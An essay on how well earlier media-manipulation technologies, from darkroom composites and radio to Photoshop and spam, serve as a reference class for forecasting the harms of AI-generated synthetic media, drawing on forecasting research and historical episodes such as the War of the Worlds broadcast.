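# How well earlier media manipulation technologies predict the harms of synthetic media

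## What is a reference class, and how is it used to forecast harm?

Synthetic media means images, video, audio or text that generative AI has produced or altered. People who study it have warned of forged evidence in elections, fraud by cloned voices, fabricated sexual images and a public that stops trusting recordings. Fakes are much older than AI. Nineteenth-century photographers combined negatives in the darkroom, Photoshop later let people do similar work on a computer, and bulk email made it cheap to send one lie to millions.

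A natural way to forecast the effects of synthetic media is to look at what happened with those earlier tools. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to learn from. Reference class forecasting means estimating the chance of an outcome from how often it occurred in that class. The method developed in project planning, where forecasters usually predict a project's completion date or cost. Harm from a technology is much harder to define and predict than either of these.

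### Kinds of fake

The simplest example of synthetic media is a picture that an image model makes from a written prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, shows pictures that four models released between March 2022 and November 2025 made when asked for an image of a person in a university meeting room explaining a diagram of cell division. The pictures became far more realistic over that time. Like much synthetic media, they don't deceive anyone about anything that matters.

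A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* (Millière, 2022) traces the word to a Reddit user who in 2017 used deep learning to put celebrities' faces on performers in pornographic videos. In a milder example from 2019, the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe worked with the Israeli startup CannyAI to make a video of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. The definition in Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act is wider and also covers AI-made depictions of objects, places and events that would falsely appear authentic.

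Cheap fakes are misleading media that people make without AI, by cutting, slowing, staging, retouching or false captioning. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* to argue that successful deception has never needed advanced technology. The New York *Evening Graphic*, for instance, was notorious in the 1920s and 1930s for passing off composite photographs as genuine, according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*.

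One category, sexual fakes, includes images made by any technique. They are nude or sexual images of a real person that someone fabricates without consent, whether with deepfake software or with scissors and paste.

### How the method works

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the procedure in three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past cases. It must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members really resemble the new case.
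2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. Where the outcome is a plain yes or no, this comes down to a base rate, the share of cases in which it occurred.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, by asking how it compares with the others.

The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year the team had a syllabus outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. As Kahneman describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he then had everyone write down privately how long it would take to give the Ministry of Education a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

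He next turned to Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, and asked about other teams that had started from nothing. How had they fared from the same stage onwards? About 40% had never finished, Fox said. Of those that did, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how their own team compared, and Fox put it below average, though not by much. The book took eight more years, and by then the ministry had lost interest. (Retellings differ in small ways: in a 2023 interview, which Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes, Kahneman put the fastest finishers at "seven, eight years".)

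Fox's other teams were the reference class. Their outcomes were summarized by the 40% failure rate and the span of seven to ten years, and "below average" described where the new team stood among them. The story is instructive because Fox's first guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's, even though he knew how the other teams had done. He had not thought to use that knowledge.

Fox's first guess was an inside view, a forecast reasoned from the particular features of the case at hand. The team assumed it would keep working at the same pace as on the chapters it had already written. But those early chapters were the easy ones, and nobody allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems to come. It was likely that something of this kind would happen, even though each particular event was unlikely. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast that starts from the results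 of similar past cases.

Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point, which the forecaster adjusts using what they know about the case. Someone guessing the height of an unknown New York woman should begin with the average for women in the city, then go up a little on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people also use "outside view" more loosely, for example when they take account of other people's opinions. Doing so may be sensible, but it isn't based on a record of outcomes.

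One story is weak evidence, and Kahneman says the accuracy of Fox's figures was "surely a fluke". Flyvbjerg has better evidence. In his data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more, and the forecasts did not become more accurate over seventy years. A planner who expects a railway line to cost $1 billion would do better to start from about $1.45 billion. In statistical terms, Flyvbjerg says, the method moves a forecaster's best guess towards the class average and widens the range of uncertainty towards the spread of outcomes in the class.

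The method helps planners because they mostly err towards optimism. It is much less clear whether forecasts of technological harm err as reliably towards alarm. *Misinformation Reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that they do, and places fears about generative AI in a long line of moral panics over new technologies. This claim about the track record of such forecasts needs to be checked.

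### Why harm is harder to forecast than a completion date

The first difficulty is that there are few cases. Rail planners can draw on decades of finished lines, but there were few tools for faking media before generative AI, however one counts them. Those tools are also not independent of one another, since Photoshop took over much of what retouchers already did by hand. If a feared harm followed three of five earlier tools, the base rate would be 60%, but reclassifying one doubtful case among the three would lower it to 40%. A standard 95% confidence interval around three in five runs from roughly 15% to 95%, and even that assumes five independent draws from the same pool.

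Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. Even for infrastructure projects, which have financial records, getting valid data on past projects is the hardest and slowest part of the work, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). In the 2023 interview, Kahneman advised trying more than one class and thinking harder if they give different forecasts. That may well happen with media manipulation tools, since people disagree about which tools belong in the class.

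Forecasters must also decide what to count as harm, because no single event marks it the way delivery to the ministry marks a finished textbook. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm occurs, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss counts as a hazard. The paper's broad definition of harm includes psychological harm, damage to reputation and harm to democratic processes.

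In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) also distinguish tangible harm, such as a financial loss, which an outsider can verify afterwards, from intangible harm, such as distress, which an outsider usually cannot observe directly. They also point to two public databases of AI incidents. Both show a steep rise, but their totals differ substantially, probably because their compilers define harm and collect cases differently. A change in definition or collection method can therefore shift the base rate for harm substantially, even if the actual amount of harm stays the same.

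The last difficulty is establishing cause. Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. That rule is sound for a single incident, but it is not enough for a comparison with earlier tools. If a fraudster clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to send money, the clone caused her loss. But if the same fraudster would have got the same sum with a bad phone line and a plausible story, synthetic media has not added to the total amount of fraud. A record of the incident can show how this victim was deceived. Finding out whether cloning has increased fraud requires figures for the whole population and an estimate of what they would have been without cloning.

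Such figures are rare. Most evidence on harmful AI-generated content comes from incident databases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some victims are too embarrassed to report what happened. A rising count of incidents may reflect more harm, more reporting or more journalists looking for cases.

### From a fake to its effect

Predicting harm from synthetic media involves four separate claims: that a fake exists, that someone sees it, that someone believes it, and that it changes what someone does or suffers. Each needs its own evidence, but arguments about synthetic media often infer harm from the mere possibility of a fake.

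The money, skill and time needed to make a convincing fake largely determine whether it gets made. These are the requirements that generative AI has most obviously reduced. Getting the fake in front of the people it is meant to affect also takes money and effort. Simon, Altay and Mercier observe that misinformation can do nothing until people see it, and that attention is finite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that distribution often costs more than production, and that AI companies investigating influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people widely shared the output.

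Belief is harder to observe. In one study that the report cites, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. This shows that the voices sounded right in a test, but not whether a bank clerk would act on a request made in a cloned voice. Experiments on persuasion have a similar gap. They generally record what people say they think before and after reading something, and changing one's mind carries higher stakes outside the laboratory.

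For harms that work by deceiving an audience, a little arithmetic keeps the stages apart:

people affected = fakes × viewers per fake × share who believe × share of believers who act or suffer

A thousandfold increase in fakes means a thousandfold increase in people affected only if the other three numbers stay the same. If total attention is fixed, viewers per fake must fall as fakes multiply, and the number of people affected may barely change. This is a serious reason not to expect mass deception just because fakes have become cheap. It applies much less to scam calls, since each call needs only one listener.

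Some harms don't require every stage. A sexual fake can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows that it is false, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A blackmailer may never show the picture to anyone except the victim. The liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, doesn't require a fake, only an audience that knows good fakes are possible. So a finding that few people share AI-made propaganda is some reason to worry less about propaganda, but it is barely relevant to blackmail.

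### When a harm counts as materialised

A feared harm has materialised when there are documented victims or a measured effect. Documented attempts are not enough.

A documented victim is a person or organisation that suffered the harm in question, according to a credible record such as a court file, a well-sourced news report or a survey. A measured effect is a change across a group, such as in votes or trust, that a study has estimated against what would have happened without the fakes. Neither definition covers a tally of fakes online, a count of views, a laboratory finding that people cannot tell real from false, or a fraud that a bank stopped in time.

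The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes evidence of both actual harm and mere exposure. Executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters who used AI-generated fakes, which is actual harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. This is also evidence of harm, though self-reports can be unreliable. The finding that 15% of UK adults have seen deepfake pornography shows only exposure.

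A single documented victim is enough for a harm to pass this test, so the test doesn't measure how common or severe the harm is, which often matters more for policy. A slow decline of trust has no individual victims to document, so it can pass only if somebody has measured it. Sometimes nobody has, and then the right verdict is "not shown", which is weaker than "did not happen". Likewise, a fear from the Photoshop years that no one ever studied has not been proven a false alarm.

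The test cannot cover wrongs that leave a forecaster no outcome to count. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) argues that making a deepfake of someone can wrong them even if it does them no harm. Such a wrong may still be a good reason for a law.

How useful the record of earlier tools is to a forecaster depends on how closely synthetic media resembles them. Some writers, including Habgood-Coote (2023) in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, stress continuity and see synthetic media as the latest of many faking tools, with important precedents in the history of photographic manipulation. Others think it differs so much from the earlier tools in cost, scale, speed or kind that their record is misleading.

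## Which earlier technologies belong in the class, and how good is the record?

The table below lists eight earlier technologies that might help forecast the harms of synthetic media, with rough dates for when each came into regular use. It shows the cost of producing a fake separately from the cost of distributing it.

| Technology | Dates | Which cost fell | Who could use it | Who checked it before publication | Main fear |
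|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkroom compositing | From the 1850s | Production | Photographers with a darkroom and the skill | Studio owners and print sellers, if anyone | Photographs would be worthless as evidence |
| Press composites | 1920s and 1930s | Production | Newspaper art departments | The editors who had ordered them | Readers would take invented scenes for news |
| Staged film | From the late 1890s | Production | Film companies | Producers and exhibitors | Audiences would take re-enactments for real footage |
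| State retouching | 1920s to 1980s | Neither, by much | Art departments of official publications | Censors, who wanted the changes | Governments would rewrite the past |
| Radio | From the 1920s | Distribution | Broadcasters with a licence | Network staff | Listeners would panic or obey |
| Digital retouching | From the 1980s | Production | Publishers at first, later anyone with a home computer | Editors in print, usually nobody online | Nobody would trust a photograph again |
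| Bulk email and robocalls | From the 1990s | Distribution | Anyone with a list of addresses or numbers | Nobody, though filters stop some of it | Fraud and endless nuisance |
| Social media bots | From about 2010 | Distribution | Anyone able to program or buy fake accounts | Nobody, though platforms delete some later | Fake crowds would sway public opinion |

The column on checking needs careful reading because a check protects the public only if the person doing it objects to fakes. The editors of the *Evening Graphic* commissioned their composites. Soviet publishing had some of the strictest gatekeepers in the table, but they produced fakes themselves. The art departments of official journals and newspapers did most of the doctoring, according to *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes* (DJangi, 2024). They airbrushed out Stalin's smallpox scars and sometimes removed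 his colleagues from photographs. Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the secret police, stands near Stalin in a photograph printed in 1937, but he had been removed when it appeared again three years later, after his execution.

Several rows are doubtful members of the class. Radio didn't forge anything, but it is included because it made reaching millions of people cheap and gave rise to the most famous media panic. Bots fake popularity, which doesn't require faking a recording. If a forecaster counts only tools for altering pictures, four rows remain. Counting every new means of communication would add the printing press, the telegraph and the telephone.

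### One new case, many classes

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the outcome may be common in one and rare in another. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle about a rodeo that many people entered without paying. Of everyone present, 99% had not paid, compared with 10% of the former Boy Scouts and 33% of the Canadians. The puzzle is to estimate how likely it is that Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout who was there, sneaked in. He is the only person there who belongs to both groups, so the estimate can't be based on other Canadian former Boy Scouts.

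In symbols, the problem arises when a case *e* belongs to two classes, *S₁* and *S₂*, neither of which contains the other, and

Pr(outcome | *S₁*) ≠ Pr(outcome | *S₂*).

Now take a question about synthetic media: will it become a routine means of cheating strangers out of money?

Suppose first that it belongs with photo editing tools, meaning darkroom compositing, press composites, state retouching and digital retouching. Arguably none of them became a routine means of fraud. Zero out of four shouldn't be read as a probability of zero, so a forecaster might use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record:

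estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

That gives 1/6, or about 17%.

Synthetic media could instead be classed with tools for contacting strangers cheaply, namely bulk email, robocalls and social media bots. Scammers adopted all three, so the same rule gives a probability of 4/5, or 80%, that they will adopt synthetic media too.

Neither number is robust. Some Victorian photographers sold faked portraits of ghosts to the bereaved, and counting that as routine fraud raises the first estimate from 17% to 33%. Which class gives the higher estimate also depends on the question. If the question is whether people will use synthetic media to put real individuals into scenes that never happened, photo editing has a record of four out of four, which gives an estimate of 83%, and the contact tools have a record of none out of three, which gives 20%.

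For fraud, the contact tools look like the better match, since a swindler has to reach a victim before deceiving them. A reasonable objection is that email and internet telephony had already made contact cheap before generative AI. A cloned voice adds a better disguise, and we can't tell from the record of bulk email how much that helps a swindler. A class that met this objection would contain only tools that both make convincing fakes and deliver them to strangers at almost no cost. No earlier technology in the table does both, so the forecaster is left, as in the rodeo puzzle, with a class that fits perfectly but has no other members.

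Roth and Tolbert offer a solution for people who make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will be readmitted, and they disagree about a large share of the patients. The hospital can check what happened to those patients, find that at least one model is wrong, and correct it. This works because there are thousands of patients. Generative AI arrives only once, so nobody can collect more cases to see which class predicted better.

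### Choosing the class to suit the answer

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people who discuss the future of AI usually used "outside view" loosely, even for extrapolating a trend or dismissing an idea because it sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. The evidence that made the outside view respectable was about reference classes, so it doesn't support the other uses.

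Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, likes reference classes and accepts analogies too. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, in which the cases may be few and only loosely similar. He objects when people use an analogy but claim the authority of a reference class.

In a comment on the post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that better vocabulary would help. He predicted that people would switch to saying "reference class forecasting" but still pick the class whose members gave the answer they wanted, and dismiss anyone who argued about details as taking the inside view. Under the test he proposed, an argument is an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. In the experiments where the outside view does well, he said, the new case is the same kind of thing as the old ones, as when someone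 predicts how late they will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late they were in previous years. That condition isn't met when someone picks five historical events with the same outcome and declares that a sixth belongs with them.

Photo editing tools fail this test as a class for synthetic media. A person used them to work on one still picture at a time, whereas a generative model also produces speech and can hold a conversation. The whole table comes closer to passing, but only because an airbrush and a radio network have so little in common that almost any new technology would fit somewhere between them. Outcomes vary widely in a class that broad, so a forecaster learns little from putting a new case into it.

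By Yudkowsky's standard, "Photoshop did little harm, so deepfakes will do little" and "spam was a disaster, so deepfakes will be" are both analogies. The 17% and 80% above are also analogies, written as percentages. They can still be useful, but anyone who relies on one has to show that the harm would come about in the same way, not just point to the tally.

### What forecasting tournaments show

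Defenders of base rates can reply that forecasters in tournaments are just as free to choose a reference class and do well anyway. Between 2010 and 2020, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran contests in which thousands of people put probabilities on world events. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, quote two answers. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The second forecaster could instead have counted every North Korean missile test, or only launches made during negotiations, and no rule determined which count was right.

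Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognise written explanations that used a comparison class, their term for a reference class. They ran it on nearly 100,000 explanations from two sets of tournaments. Forecasters whose explanations scored higher were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers and 0.32 in the earlier and larger Good Judgment Project, where the use of comparison classes predicted accuracy better than any other feature of the writing they measured.

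This is decent but limited evidence that base rates help even when forecasters choose their own reference class. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. The program looked for words such as "year", "average" and "last", so it could detect that someone had used a reference class but not whether they had chosen it sensibly. People who look up base rates may also be better forecasters for other reasons, such as being more diligent.

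Randomised experiments deal with that last worry. Over four years, training of an hour or less that included comparison classes improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6% to 12%. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from comparison classes, because in the first year a different course, which taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, helped just as much.

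The tournament questions also differed from those people ask about synthetic media. Questions in the 2019 contest stayed open for 97 days on average, whereas forecasts of social harm extend years ahead. Only 15 of the contest's 399 questions were about technology, and one of those was whether two telecoms companies would announce a deal. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They expect predictability to fall with time, though at varying rates. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, which suggests that knowing a subject well may help.

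Accountability may be a more important difference than any of these. A tournament forecaster who picks a self-serving class loses points within months, while nobody scores an essayist who does the same to argue about deepfakes. The tournament results are good evidence that base rates can be useful even when people choose the class freely, but those forecasters had a reason to choose honestly. A writer on deepfakes can recover a little of that discipline by naming the class before looking up how its members turned out.

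### Fakes that nobody noticed

Even a well-chosen class is limited by its historical record, which mostly covers the fakes that people caught.

The Library of Congress holds a photograph that appears to show General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback at City Point, Virginia, during the American Civil War. It is a composite from about 1902, well after Grant's death. According to DJangi, the head probably comes from an 1864 portrait of Grant, the horse and body come from a picture of another general, and the background comes from a third picture. No one at the library suspected this until 2007, when Kathryn Blackwell, an assistant, was refiling the print and thought something looked off.

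Historians can't tell from the fakes they have caught how many they have missed. Suppose they know of 40 faked photographs from some period. If those are 80% of the fakes, they have missed 10, but if those are 20%, they have missed 160. The missed fakes aren't a random sample, either, since the best fakes are the most likely to be missed. The record therefore can't establish that people generally see through fakes, because it includes only the ones that someone detected.

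The record leaves out fakes that were never discovered, which makes the past look safer than it was. The size of this bias depends on the type of harm. People usually notice when they have lost their savings, but a voter may never learn that a picture was false, so the record should be more complete for fraud than for political deception. Some fakes that go unnoticed may also do little harm. The Grant composite flattered a dead general, and it is hard to name anyone it hurt. The unknown number of undiscovered fakes therefore makes past harm more uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the harm was large.

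### Panics that were smaller than their reputation

Other parts of the record exaggerate past harms. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which told of a Martian invasion partly through mock news bulletins. The next day's newspapers reported panic across the country. A few days later, a *New York Times* writer worried about the "unconscious hypnotism" of listeners, according to Pacific Standard's *Invaders in Our Living Room*.

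The audience data, however, suggest that few people heard Welles's play. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow wrote in Slate (2013) that the ratings company C.E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households that evening and asked what they were listening to. Only 2% named the play or something else that indicated CBS. A popular comedy show was on at the same time, and several CBS stations had replaced Welles with local programmes. According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, reporters at the *Long Island Daily Press* called 50 people and found four listeners, none of them upset.

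Pooley and Socolow conclude that almost nobody was fooled. The 2% figure alone doesn't establish this, because 2% of the roughly 35 million US households is about 700,000 homes, which could have included many frightened people. No one in the survey said they were listening to a news broadcast, which is stronger evidence. About 100 of the homes surveyed were tuned in, and when none of 100 cases shows a feature, the usual 95% upper limit for its true frequency is around 3%, which here would be some 20,000 homes nationwide. This estimate is rough, since Hooper reached only homes with telephones and would have missed listeners who had run outside to warn the neighbours.

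The claim of a mass panic rests largely on *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), in which the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that about a million people had been frightened. He relied on a poll taken six weeks later, after all the publicity, and acknowledged that it gave an audience more than twice as large as any other known measure did. He also grouped together listeners who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", although a good thriller will excite most of its audience. His colleagues checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated people for shock and found it false. Six New York hospitals had no record of any cases caused by the broadcast.

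Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, report from archival records that Cantril's radio research project was short of money and publications at the time of the broadcast, and its grant was up for renewal. The team's early in-depth interviews were with frightened listeners, so they help explain why people were frightened but are poor evidence of how many were. Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate, since radio had been taking their advertising. That doesn't prove they did, and papers in some cities reported that nothing much had happened locally. But a forecaster who records that radio caused a mass panic is relying on researchers and newspapers that both stood to gain from a big story.

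In the subliminal advertising scare of 1957, the evidence of harm was bogus. James Vicary, a market researcher, called a press conference that September to announce an experiment at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he said that for six weeks he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds, too briefly for anyone to read. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* reports his claim that popcorn sales rose by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. A public outcry about mind control followed.

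Vicary had no control group and never published the study in a scientific journal, and other researchers failed to reproduce the result. In 1962 he told *Advertising Age* that his data were "too small to be meaningful" (Ornes, 2008, *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*). In other accounts, he confessed to making the whole thing up.

Later research found at most a weak version of the effect Vicary had claimed, far short of the power people feared. A 1996 meta-analysis put the correlation between subliminal advertising and consumers' choices at about 0.06, close to zero. *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006) described two laboratory experiments in which flashing the name of the drink Lipton Ice made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. Other experimenters then found that the effect disappeared when they added a 15-minute delay before the choice,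 and a team that tested 146 thirsty people found no effect.

The 1938 headlines about the "War of the Worlds" broadcast and the 1957 sales figures for subliminal advertising seemed to show two cases of mass manipulation by new media, but checking showed that neither was real.

### Which old alarms people collect

Writers now cite both episodes as examples of how people overreact to new media. For decades, textbooks used the *War of the Worlds* broadcast to show how easily the mass media could panic the public. BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* and many similar articles now use it to show how easily people believe stories of mass panic.

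Lists of moral panics are biased toward false alarms, because hardly anyone calls a fear a moral panic once it has come true. In 1975 the network engineer Jon Postel warned that computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had no way to refuse unwanted messages. He was right about junk mail, so these lists don't include his warning alongside the fears about comic books and subliminal advertising.

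Collecting cases selectively can greatly distort the record. If 10 of 20 alarms about new media proved justified, a writer collecting foolish panics might remember nine of the false alarms and two of the justified ones. Only two of those 11, or 18%, were justified, although the real share was half. A writer collecting ignored warnings would make the opposite mistake. This is a reason to be careful with the argument of Simon, Altay and Mercier that fears about generative AI belong to a long line of moral panics. The line is real, but its length is little evidence of how often such fears are wrong unless someone has also counted the ones that were right.

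An alarm can also look silly because people acted on it. After the Welles broadcast, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission got the radio networks to agree informally to stop using fictional news flashes. American radio had no second scare on that scale, but we can't tell from this whether the agreement worked or listeners had been in little danger all along. The fairest approach would be to follow up every warning about new media published in a chosen year, including those now forgotten.

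## Did faked pictures destroy trust in recordings?

Writers have predicted at least three times, in 1869, 1985 and 2018, that faked pictures would leave nobody able to trust recordings any more. Each prediction came just after the public had noticed a new way of faking pictures. The wording has barely changed, which makes the prediction unusually easy to check.

### The prediction in 1869, 1985 and 2018

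In 1862 a Boston photographer, William Mumler, began making portraits that showed a translucent ghost beside the sitter. Many customers recognised the ghost as a dead relative. Other photographers suspected double exposures, but a few sceptics who went into the darkroom with him couldn't work out how he did it. In 1869 New York's city marshal charged him with fraud. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future*, the showman P. T. Barnum testified against him and brought a fake ghost portrait of himself to show how easy the trick was. After more than a month the judge let Mumler go because the prosecution hadn't proved any trickery.

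On 4 May 1869, a columnist in the New York *World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The column, which Habgood-Coote reprints, also imagines a picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's arms. The columnist feared that faked pictures could damage private reputations and leave future historians unsure which pictures to believe.

In 1871 the portrait photographer Eugène Appert faked scenes of atrocities by pasting the heads of Paris Commune members onto pictures of actors, and at least one historian in the 1930s still took the results for real photographs of staged events. But there is no sign that people in general stopped believing photographs, and it isn't clear how much they had believed them to begin with. The columnist thought people treasured photographs because they couldn't lie. But Peter Manseau, who wrote a book about the trial, told Smithsonian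 magazine that people of the time had no notion that a picture should be objective, and he suspects that many took the ghosts seriously without taking them literally. If he is right, 1869 is a poor test of whether faked pictures destroy trust, because people did not yet have that trust to lose.

People still had plenty of trust in recordings in 1985. Barrie (2025), in *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI*, recounts that in 1982 *National Geographic* used new digital software to move the pyramids of Giza closer together on its cover. In 1985 the American magazine *Whole Earth Review* ran a cover with flying saucers over San Francisco and a headline announcing the end of photography "as evidence of anything". The discussion inside opened with an imaginary lawyer who asks a judge to exclude a photograph of his client in a motel bedroom with a woman who isn't his wife. Without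 trying to show that the picture is fake, the lawyer argues that it could be and that no one can prove it isn't. He says retouching might cost a few thousand dollars, far less than the money at stake in the case, and that film, videotape and audiotape should be excluded too.

The magazine attributed this speech to "some lawyer, any day now". Thirty-three years later, Reason's *Before People Fretted About Fake Videos, People Fretted About Fake Photographs* pointed out that courts still accepted photographs and had generally agreed standards for authenticating them. The article was responding to the journalist Franklin Foer's 2018 warning in *The Atlantic* that fake video would bring about "the collapse of reality". Other writers that year predicted an "infopocalypse" and "reality apathy".

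Kevin Kelly, one of the 1985 participants, made a much better forecast than the one on the cover. He called the previous hundred years of reliable photography an anomaly and said that people would now have to judge a picture as they judge print, by whether they trust its publisher.

Trust did not collapse after the warnings of 1869 and 1985. Laplace's rule, applied to zero collapses in two cases, would give deepfakes a 25% chance of causing one. But these cases are weaker evidence than two cases would normally be, because writers can repeat a prediction of collapse only if trust has survived the last one. If photographs had lost all credibility in 1869, *Whole Earth Review* could not have predicted in 1985 that they would. Any such series therefore consists of failed predictions followed by one undecided case, however large the risk was at the time. Forecasters can learn from it only by finding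 out why trust survived.

### How newspapers came to condemn faking

The best early evidence comes from newspapers, which once routinely faked pictures. Until the 1880s printers couldn't reproduce photographs directly, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Half-tone printing made copying unnecessary, but the embellishment continued. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered all their photographs to some degree. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". The same year, filmmakers covering the Spanish-American War staged cavalry charges and used toy boats for the naval battles.

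In the essay Cardiff University published, Habgood-Coote calls the illustrated press of those decades perhaps the best historical model for what pessimists expect from deepfakes. If the pessimists are right about how trust works, he argues, American readers should have become sceptical of newspaper photographs in general. The historian Andie Tucher describes a different outcome. In the 1880s reporters often invented details to add colour to a story, and "fake" was a neutral word for doing so. By the late 1890s they defined themselves as people who reported facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers then did the same, stressing that a camera records mechanically, publicly committing themselves to the truth, and calling colleagues who altered pictures "fakers".

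Not everyone agreed. In 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America, "I believe in faking", arguing that it served a higher truth than mere realism. A bill against fake photographs appeared in 1912, which suggests that professional shame hadn't ended the practice.

The *Evening Graphic*'s composites of the 1920s and 1930s were a late exception. In January 1927, for instance, the paper illustrated the scandal of "Peaches" and "Daddy" Browning with a made-up scene. In 1884 this would have been only an extreme form of normal practice. The composites made the paper notorious, which is a sign that standards had changed, but it kept printing them. After the 1930s, Habgood-Coote says, manipulation became less common and survived mainly in art, propaganda and satire.

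Tucher's history shows that a profession can bring its own faking under control. It is weaker evidence about readers, because nobody polled them in 1890. They may have believed the pictures all along, or they may have grown suspicious, and photographers may have adopted the new standard to win them back. If they did grow suspicious, the pessimists' theory is right about the distrust and wrong only in treating it as permanent. The profession's success also depended on the fakers having employers and professional reputations to protect.

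### Why did Photoshop bring no collapse?

Photoshop should have been a harder test of trust in photographs, because its use spread well beyond professionals. In 1994 an article in *Science* warned that digital image fraud could leave no trace. Yet by the 2000s, according to Barrie, public debate had largely shifted to narrower issues, such as the airbrushing of celebrities on magazine covers.

The philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom Habgood-Coote quotes, wrote in 2016 that photographs kept their value as evidence because manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished" in the fields that use them as evidence. He denied that difficulty was a factor, since the software made manipulation easy. Barrie suggests nearly the opposite. As more people tried early versions of Photoshop, they may have found that a good fake was still hard to make and concluded that fakes wouldn't spread unchecked. Even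 professionals in a hurry produced images with stretched necks and missing arms.

These explanations imply opposite forecasts for synthetic media. If punishment protected photographs, easier faking should matter little as long as newsrooms and courts keep punishing it. If difficulty protected them, that protection is gone, because anyone can now get a convincing picture by typing a sentence. The Photoshop years can't show which explanation is right, because professions punished fakes and good fakes took some skill throughout. Someone who argues that deepfakes will do no harm because Photoshop did none is assuming, usually without saying so, that Lopes is right.

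Individual cases provide a little evidence. *National Geographic* had the skill and equipment to move the pyramids in a photograph, so difficulty was no obstacle. It quickly reversed its policy on altering photographs because of the outcry, some of which came from inside the magazine. That fits Lopes's account. But fear of punishment evidently didn't stop everyone. In 1997 a British newspaper printed a picture of Princess Diana in which someone had rotated Dodi Al Fayed's head so that the two seemed about to kiss.

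The picture of John Kerry and Jane Fonda that circulated during the 2004 US presidential campaign fits Lopes's argument less well. It appeared to show Kerry, a Vietnam veteran and the Democratic candidate, sharing a stage with an actress whom many conservatives loathed for opposing the war. Someone had combined two photographs and added a false Associated Press credit. The picture started on a website devoted to attacking Kerry, then reached newspapers and cable television, and was exposed as a fake a week after the *New York Times* wrote about it. The norms of photojournalism have little influence on people who run a website like that. If fakes of that quality were rare in 2004, the more likely reason is that few people could make them.

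Both explanations may therefore be right, but for different pictures. Punishment deters faking in newsrooms and forensic laboratories, while difficulty used to limit what everyone else could fake. If so, easier faking should do little to reduce trust in a photograph from a reputable publisher but greatly reduce trust in a clip from a stranger's account, which is roughly what Kelly predicted in 1985.

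### What is a recording worth?

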